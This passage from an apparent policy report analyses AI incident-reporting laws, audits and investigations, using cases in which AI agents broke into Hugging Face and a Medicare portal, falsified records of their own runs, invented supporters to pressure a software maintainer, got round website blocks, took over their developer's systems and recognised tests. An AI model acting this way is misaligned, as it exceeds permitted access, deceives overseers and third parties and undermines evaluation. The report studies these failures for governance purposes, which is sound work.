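On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach and said it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for frontier developers, who would have to maintain security controls throughout development, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt when standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

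Most details are still undecided, including which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as "rapidly" and how large the penalties would be. The bill is due in parliament in 2027. The government has released the review's recommendations but not the full review.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the June break-in. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of an investigation doesn't mean the break-in was lawful. The case also illustrates a legal gap, since hacking laws usually require intent and OpenAI says it did not intend what its models did.

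The government is therefore considering an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under an AI version, prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. The case would depend on whether the company's precautions were good enough, and the US agencies' ten practices would be an obvious starting point for judging them.

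A reporting rule would have shortened the Medicare delay by up to 30 days, but it would not have affected the first 54 days, when the company had not yet noticed the incident. Shortening that period depends on monitoring, so the proposed duty to maintain security controls may matter more than the reporting duty, which has attracted most of the attention.

### Who investigates someone else's agent?

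Services Australia had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, but its staff had to work out what the agent had done, and the Australian Signals Directorate had to help. Stone asked how much staff time this took, whether the agency needed outside help and what other work had to wait, but nobody could say. The answers matter because AI companies advertise the hours their agents save, and some of those savings may be offset by extra work for other people.

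Failed attempts to break into a site also take up staff time at the organisation targeted. OpenAI has found that its agents tried to get into several other sites, including some belonging to the US government. If 1,000 organisations each spent two days of staff time checking that such an attempt had failed, the total would be 2,000 working days, or about nine years of one person's work. The developer's costs would not include any of that time.

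Developers have too little reason to be careful. OpenAI pays for all of the extra 20 per cent of computing that its monitoring needs, while part of the benefit goes to organisations that will never know the monitoring protected them. OpenAI's failures do cause it some harm, through delayed research, bad publicity and angry governments. But that harm depends on the incident becoming public, so it also gives a company a reason to keep quiet.

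Part of the victim's work is avoidable because the developer already holds most of the evidence. If the developer sends a full record of what the agent opened and changed, the victim can check those files first instead of having to examine the whole server. Sending the record takes little effort, but the victim may still want independent evidence before trusting an account from the company responsible.

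Liability law determines whether victims can recover the rest of their losses, but many would never file a claim. The maintainer who refused the malicious code during AISI's test had to read it, reply to supporters the agent had invented, and decide whom to believe. Maintainers of open-source projects often do this work unpaid.

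## Does mandatory incident reporting work?

No law set a deadline for OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, and the company took 30 days to do so. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents, although New York's and Illinois's take effect only in January 2027. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to warn the Australian agency, and it is doubtful whether the state laws cover even the break-in at Hugging Face.

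### What a report is for

An incident report can warn people who may be harmed next, bring help to a victim, teach other developers what went wrong, or give an authority the facts it needs to punish a careless company. One report rarely does all of this well. A warning is most useful within hours, when the company still knows little, but working out a reliable lesson can take months. People also admit mistakes more readily when they can stay anonymous, which makes it harder for an authority to know whom to punish.

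*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and dams. It finds that few systems try both to help people learn from incidents and to punish companies, and it suggests separate systems for the two aims. A company will probably report very little if it has to report to the agency that fines it.

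Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made the case that persuaded California to require incident reporting. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they argued mainly that a government needs to learn about the harm AI does after release, because even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure. They added that existing regulators could often act on such reports without new powers.

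### Who must report what, and when

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some companies | Set by each member state |
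| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | One of the most capable models leads to any of those harms or to a serious cybersecurity breach | The same, plus 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the Act) |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
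| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident. It first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York adopted it in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and Illinois did the same in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An event qualifies if it meets any one of four clauses:

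- **Weights:** somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
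- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A frontier model, for this purpose, is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every developer of one must report incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined for failing to do so.

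### Which EU duties apply now

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, to take effect in stages. In July 2026, amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), most of these rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

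Article 73 has probably applied since its original date, 2 August 2026, but until December 2027 there is hardly anything for it to apply to. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, describes the postponed rules as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in the ninth. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the test for deciding which systems those are.

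The reporting duty that matters today is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has the same duty to report but is not bound by the code's deadlines.

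The Omnibus also made the AI Office the main supervisor of products that companies build on their own models, which would include ChatGPT. Orrick notes that the office will receive the serious-incident reports for these products and can inspect companies in person.

### Testing the laws on three incidents

| Test | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June | AI Security Institute test, July |
|---|---|---|---|
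| State laws: weights | No | No | No |
| State laws: catastrophe | No | No | No |
| State laws: loss of control | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody was hurt |
| State laws: deception | Arguable | No sign of it | No, because the agents deceived outsiders |
| EU Act: death, serious harm, infrastructure or rights | Arguable | Unlikely | No |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |

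New York's and Illinois's laws did not yet apply to any of these incidents, but the answers would be the same under all three state laws.

In the Hugging Face break-in, agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, which is the kind of conduct the catastrophe clause describes. But the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Agents did falsify some records of their own runs, but a company that preferred not to report could argue that an automated scorer is not one of its "controls or monitoring", that the whole episode took place in an evaluation, and that a hunt for test answers does not show a higher risk of catastrophe. If a court had a 60 per cent chance of rejecting each argument, independently of the others, it would have about a 22 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of rejecting all three.

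The EU code fits the break-in better because it covers cyberattacks whether or not anybody is hurt. But the EU's duties concern models that companies put on the European market, and most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, so a report was probably due.

In the Medicare case, the agent got around a website's blocks, not OpenAI's own controls, so no clause of the state definition fits. If the EU code applied to a break-in in Australia, its five-day limit would have run out on 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, but that report would have gone to Brussels. Older data breach laws wouldn't have helped either, because they typically place the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, and Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in.

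The state laws do not require the AI Security Institute to report incidents, because it only tests other people's models. That duty would fall on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models misbehaved. The deception clause does not cover the agent that invented people to trick a software maintainer, because the maintainer was not the agent's developer.

Lawmakers appear to have intended the state definition for catastrophes and left small break-ins to other laws. But three of its four clauses apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened, so only the deception clause could give officials a warning in advance.

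### Injury, evaluations and the start of the clock

The injury requirement has some strange results. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report the incident if one person broke a wrist as a result, but not if the model did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The laws do not define loss of control or explain whether a model "causes" an injury when it shuts down a hospital's booking system and a patient's operation comes too late.

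The rule on stolen weights is even harder to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft unless somebody was injured. Any injuries might come months later in another country, where the developer couldn't see them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that companies should report before harm is confirmed when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. The theft of weights meets all three, at least for a model that can help make weapons.

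Gomez and colleagues say SB 53 also counts stolen weights that lead to property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, where it helps decide which employees are protected. The definition companies must use for reporting leaves out property damage, so the gap is wider than they suggest.

The exception for evaluations is also unclear. It applies when a test is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI's July test was designed to elicit hacking, so on a strict reading the exception doesn't apply. A looser reading would exempt anything that happens during a test, and tests are the most common source of these incidents. The Hugging Face break-in, all four of Anthropic's incidents and the break-ins during Irregular's tests began in evaluations. The strict reading seems better, since the exception is presumably meant to let developers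 test for deception without filing a report each time they find some.

The states also start their reporting periods at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and a company that is still investigating might say it has not discovered anything yet. Illinois avoids this by counting from the moment the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York counts from either a reasonable belief or a formal determination, but does not specify which applies when they fall on different days.

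### How aviation gets people to confess

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

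The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began handling the reports in 1976. Wei and Heim call this programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the gold standard for voluntary reporting, largely because NASA does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity.

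People who report also get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years are not eligible. NASA removes names and other identifying details, publishes the reports in a database and sends alerts about urgent hazards. It receives around 100,000 reports a year.

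Flying on US airlines has become much safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and training also improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reports. The volume of reports is better evidence for the narrower point that many people will describe their own mistakes when the rules protect them.

An AI version would need some changes. The system works partly because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so it is hard to guess which one wrote a report. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so readers of a detailed report might identify the company even with its name removed. Individual employees would be easier to protect. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians, according to the longer version of the same paper, Wei and Heim (2025). With a similar scheme, the staff who saw the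 unusual network activity at OpenAI on 27 June could have described it to a neutral body without accusing anyone.

This kind of immunity would not have to cover a case like the Medicare portal. Once an agent has broken into someone's website, the event is no longer a near miss, and the aviation rules also exclude accidents from protection.

### Letters to the victims of data breaches

The best measurements of what mandatory notification achieves come from data breach laws. From 2003, US states began requiring companies to write to people whose personal information had been lost or stolen. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

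Using complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. They also cite a figure of up to 35 per cent for the share of known identity thefts that came from corporate breaches, so the laws would have prevented at most about 2 per cent of all identity theft. Identity theft cost companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, so 2 per cent would be worth a little over $1 billion a year.

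The true effect may be somewhat larger. People who receive a warning letter check their bank statements more carefully, and may report thefts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Companies that operate in many states may also have written to all their customers once a few states required it, which would have reduced theft in states without a law and made the laws' effect look smaller.

The breach laws had a modest benefit, which depended on the letters reaching people who could act on them. Customers could cancel their cards, and companies had a reason to improve their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters. Under the state AI laws, reports go confidentially to officials. If only an emergency office in Sacramento has read a report, victims won't know to change their passwords. I therefore expect these laws to help victims less than the breach laws did, unless officials pass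 the warnings on quickly.

### How much do companies leave out?

Incidents that companies conceal are hard to count, but investigators have occasionally managed it. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the computers of Hive, a criminal group that locked up victims' files and demanded ransoms, and for about seven months it could see whom Hive had attacked. The bureau's director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported to the police or the FBI.

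Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne found in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018) that a company's share price fell by about 0.7 per cent when it disclosed an attack itself, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month when outsiders discovered an attack it had kept quiet. This suggests that managers tend to hide the more serious attacks, though part of the larger fall may be investors punishing the company for its secrecy.

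Reporting of wildlife collisions is much more complete. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. Pilots aren't blamed for these collisions, which presumably makes them more willing to report. At least ten other systems also add reports to the main one, so if one person doesn't report an incident, somebody else may. AI incidents usually have several potential witnesses too, such as the cloud company, the victim and the developer's own staff. All three state laws let members of the public report incidents, although in California the office must review reports from developers and only "may" review the rest.

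The fines are too small to change whether a large company reports an incident. If a concealed incident has a one in five chance of coming to light, the expected fine in California is at most $200,000, which is trivial compared with the delayed product, bad publicity and lawsuits that a report might bring. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million, so the expected fine is at most €60 million. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum, but the EU's penalty is at least large enough for a board to discuss.

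### Near misses

Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria on ten AI incidents to see which deserved an international response (five), an alert (two) or neither (three). One alert concerned a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. Little harm had followed, but the criteria treated it as a warning because the same weakness could affect other systems. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria and chose the incidents themselves, so the test is better at revealing gaps than at proving that the criteria work.

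The events at OpenAI in early July show what a rule on near misses might add. After a software service failed late on 4 July, staff learned that test agents had taken administrator control of it. No outsider had lost anything yet. If the law had required a report within 72 hours, officials would have received it by about 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day limit would have allowed the report to arrive as late as about 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Even the early report would have helped only if the official who read it had followed it up more thoroughly than OpenAI's staff did.

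The main objection to mandatory reporting is the number of reports it would produce. Suppose that developers ran 20 million tests a year and that one in 2,000 produced a near miss. That would make 10,000 reports, and if each took three hours to read and check, the work would occupy about 18 people full-time. This is affordable, but the important reports would be easy to miss among the trivial ones. Requiring reports only of near misses that reveal a weakness in other companies' systems would avoid much of this problem, but a company often can't tell whether others share its weakness.

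### One fault in many copies

The catastrophe clause applies to damage from "a single incident", which is ambiguous when thousands of instances run at once. If one faulty model update led agents at 2,000 companies to do $1 million of damage each, the total would be $2 billion. That is over the $1 billion threshold if all of it counts as one incident, but if each company's loss is a separate incident, each is far below it.

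The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to add together computer incidents that share a root cause. It also sets measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. Thresholds like these would suit AI incidents better than a choice between one injury and $1 billion.

Counting by root cause also has a weakness, because companies often don't know the cause when the deadline arrives. In Irregular's tests, four developers had incidents that shared a cause, but each could see only its own. A regulator that received four brief reports in the same month might have noticed the connection before any of the companies did. But Irregular, which knew most about the cause, would have had no duty to report because it is a testing company.

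These gaps are widespread. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that do not host a frontier developer, including the EU and Kenya. They found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they collected were in binding law.

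### Who reads the reports, and who else hears

All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Secrecy encourages companies to be candid and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses that haven't been fixed. But a secret report can warn others only if an official passes it on, and outsiders can't check whether a company has complied. For example, the public can't find out from California's records whether OpenAI reported the July break-in to the state.

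The states will publish yearly summaries without company names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's first summary will be an early sign of whether developers are reporting incidents under the law. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary of one or two incidents might either identify the company or be too vague to be useful. NASA's alerts suggest a better compromise. An office could tell every developer within days that an agent had escaped through a misconfigured connection, without naming the agent's developer.

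The offices that receive the reports also need staff who can understand them. New York's Department of Financial Services has some relevant experience, because it has taken reports of cyber incidents from banks and insurers on a 72-hour deadline since 2017. California's Office of Emergency Services is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the states' reporting schemes, but California's law does not.

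*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Information exchange between countries was also weak.

### When to tell another country

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the outside world found out mainly because workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. Within months, governments agreed on a treaty requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. No equivalent treaty covers AI incidents, and Australia learned about the Medicare break-in from a company's email.

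Public health offers a more detailed model. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments must report even a single case of smallpox or of a new type of human influenza. They must report any other outbreak within 24 hours if they judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

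The Hugging Face break-in would meet that standard, since it was highly unusual and the company has users worldwide. The Medicare break-in would too, because the agent's operator and the victim were in different countries. Gomez and colleagues propose an international response when containing an incident needs help from abroad, or when permanent damage in one country affects others. Neither test fits the Medicare case very well, because OpenAI could stop its own agent, nobody has reported lasting damage, and the Australians only needed to know about the break-in.

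The state laws do little to help warnings reach other countries. California and Illinois let officials forward reports to the federal government and to their own state's institutions, but neither law lists foreign governments. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", might be broad enough to include them. In any case, a warning passed from a company to a state office, then to Washington and then to Canberra would probably arrive late.

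Governments may also hesitate to share details of an unrepaired weakness with countries they don't trust. But a first warning that gave only the time of entry, the system reached and the internet addresses used would be almost useless to a rival state.

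## Can outside audits find problems before they become incidents?

Even the quickest incident report comes after something has gone wrong, but an audit, in which an outsider examines a company's systems and safety claims, could find the fault earlier. In May 2026 the research group METR published a review based on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with a lot of unpublished information from the companies. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A list of past escapes doesn't show a company which of its own test systems is vulnerable, and no rule required the four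 companies to check.

### What an auditor can examine

Outsiders can examine AI companies in three ways. A procedure audit checks whether a company has sensible safety rules and follows them. A model test puts a model in chosen situations and records what it does. An incident investigation reconstructs one event and its causes.

| Event in 2026 | What a procedure audit could have caught | What a model test could have caught | What investigating earlier incidents could have caught |
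|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hacking tests that ran without close monitoring or a clear rule for stopping them | Agents that look for ways to cheat when a task is impossible | The message board that agents had used since May |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | An internet connection the models were not supposed to have | Models that attack a real company because it shares a fictional target's name | Probably nothing, since nobody had noticed an earlier case |
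| Medicare portal | The lack of a quick way to warn an outside victim | Agents that get round a website's blocks | Agents' use of other people's access tokens in May |

Model tests would have added the least, because METR's review had already shown that agents behave this way. A procedure audit would probably have been more useful. It would not have found the flaw in OpenAI's package service, which the service's own maker did not know about, but it could have found that nobody was watching the tests closely. Even that would have depended on the auditor asking which services the supposedly isolated agents shared, rather than just recording them as isolated.

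### Which audits are binding

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the published plans in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). The audit checks procedures, and developers write most of the standard they have to meet, so a company with a vague plan could pass more easily than one that promised a lot.

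The version of the bill that the state Senate passed, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, has some useful protections. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. Officials, too, are entitled only to a redacted copy. Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalties as failing to report an incident.

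The White House accord comes sooner but has much less force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are common standards to check against. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" convene them by the end of January.

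President Trump called the accord's standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They don't appear to be legally binding. By early October the government had not given its new AI task force a role in enforcing them, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* A company without an auditor on 1 January will face awkward questions but no fine under the accord. One that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might be in more trouble, since general consumer law prohibits deceptive claims.

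| Arrangement | Must a developer have an audit? | Who hires the auditor? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Promised by 31 December 2026 | The developer | None |
| California's two laws of September 2026 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | Auditors can lose their registration |
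| Federal draft of June 2026 | It would, every six months | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

California regulates AI auditors, but its two new laws do not require companies to be audited. From 2029 auditors must register with the state, and nobody may audit work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said the industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

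The federal draft would give auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, also calls for independent verification and would replace state laws on frontier safety, including Illinois's. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September. If Congress acts before 2028, Illinois's first audits may never take place.

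None of these arrangements requires an independent investigation after an incident.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues investigate the Hugging Face break-in and set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid what they did. OpenAI had requested one of the seven, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the break-in. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

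OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits, they had records from about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, they received nearly 1,200 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. A report written after the first two days would have included this error.

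The agreement excluded the subjects that matter most for prevention. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also could not examine the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, search the training data and interview staff. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke with nine researchers and read the agents' records, which is perhaps half of what METR wants.

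OpenAI's right to redact seems to have done less damage. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also state at the top of the report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Any audit report could easily include such a statement. It also gives the company a reason to redact sparingly, because the investigators can tell readers that something is missing even if they can't describe it.

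Investigators who refuse a fee avoid one conflict of interest, but if their work depends on access, they still need the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

The volume of evidence made the investigators dependent on OpenAI in another way. If each of the roughly 1,300 records averaged a million tokens, probably an underestimate, one person reading at normal speed would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to help read them. They found no case where it had lied, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

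Air accident investigators work on stronger terms. The US National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate, can subpoena evidence, and publishes its own conclusions. It invites the aircraft's maker to supply experts, but the maker can't edit the report. These investigations commonly take a year or more, whereas Wijk and colleagues published 44 days after the attack ended. AI companies change their systems so quickly that a report after 18 months might describe a set-up nobody uses any more, so a fast, narrow investigation is worth having, but it shouldn't replace the slower kind.

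### What happens when companies choose their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat ran an unusually good test of the arrangement that Illinois and the White House have adopted. Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of highly polluting factories, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's regulator in 473 factories. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

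Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but re-measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

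The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't establish how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the re-measuring or the pay. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an inspector can re-measure smoke from a chimney in an afternoon, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. This makes an AI auditor's work harder to check and arguably gives a friendly auditor more room to be lenient.

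Bommasani and colleagues distinguish assessments by developers, by contractors, and by third parties with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By this classification, the auditors in Illinois and under the accord will be contractors, even if the law calls them something else. Illinois could come closer to the Gujarat design with little new administration if it assigned auditors to developers at random and paid them from the fees it will charge large developers.

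Accurate findings don't help unless somebody acts on them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the same four researchers arranged for the regulator to inspect some factories more often. The regulator was more than twice as likely to cite those factories for breaking the rules, but no more likely to impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

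New York City's law on hiring software shows a different failure, in which few audits are published. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that employers using automated tools to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found that 18 had posted an audit (under 5 per cent) and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

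Some of the 373 employers may have been exempt, because the law covers an employer only if its software plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers judge this for themselves, so an outsider can't tell which ones are exempt and which are ignoring the rule. The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

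Illinois avoids most of this because its law applies to only a handful of developers, identified by their revenue and the computing power used in training. A missing audit would be obvious. Illinois is more likely to have the Gujarat problem, in which audits are done but may be too lenient.

### Yearly audits of models that change every few months

Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and an auditor needs two months to examine one. The report on January's model comes out in March, and a new model replaces January's in April. With one audit a year, the latest report describes the current model for one month in twelve. Auditing every six months, as in the federal draft, raises this to two months in twelve.

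Procedures change more slowly, so a procedure audit stays useful for longer, but it can still miss a problem that comes and goes. An auditor who visited OpenAI for two weeks at a random time of year would have had about a one in five chance (74 days out of 365) of being there during any of the sixty days between the first message-board note and the July break-in. Even an auditor who was there then might not have noticed anything.

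Auditors could be given continuous access to alerts, test records and decisions to continue or stop. Mondaq reports that California's governor ordered a study of whether auditors could work on site at frontier AI companies, with recommendations due in November 2026. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and it normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

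Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had a near miss in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The damage had built up over years while inspectors were on site. An auditor who is always present will see more, but may also get used to what they see.

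### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Official tests missed this for years, until researchers put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and records from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for a human comparison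 group. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

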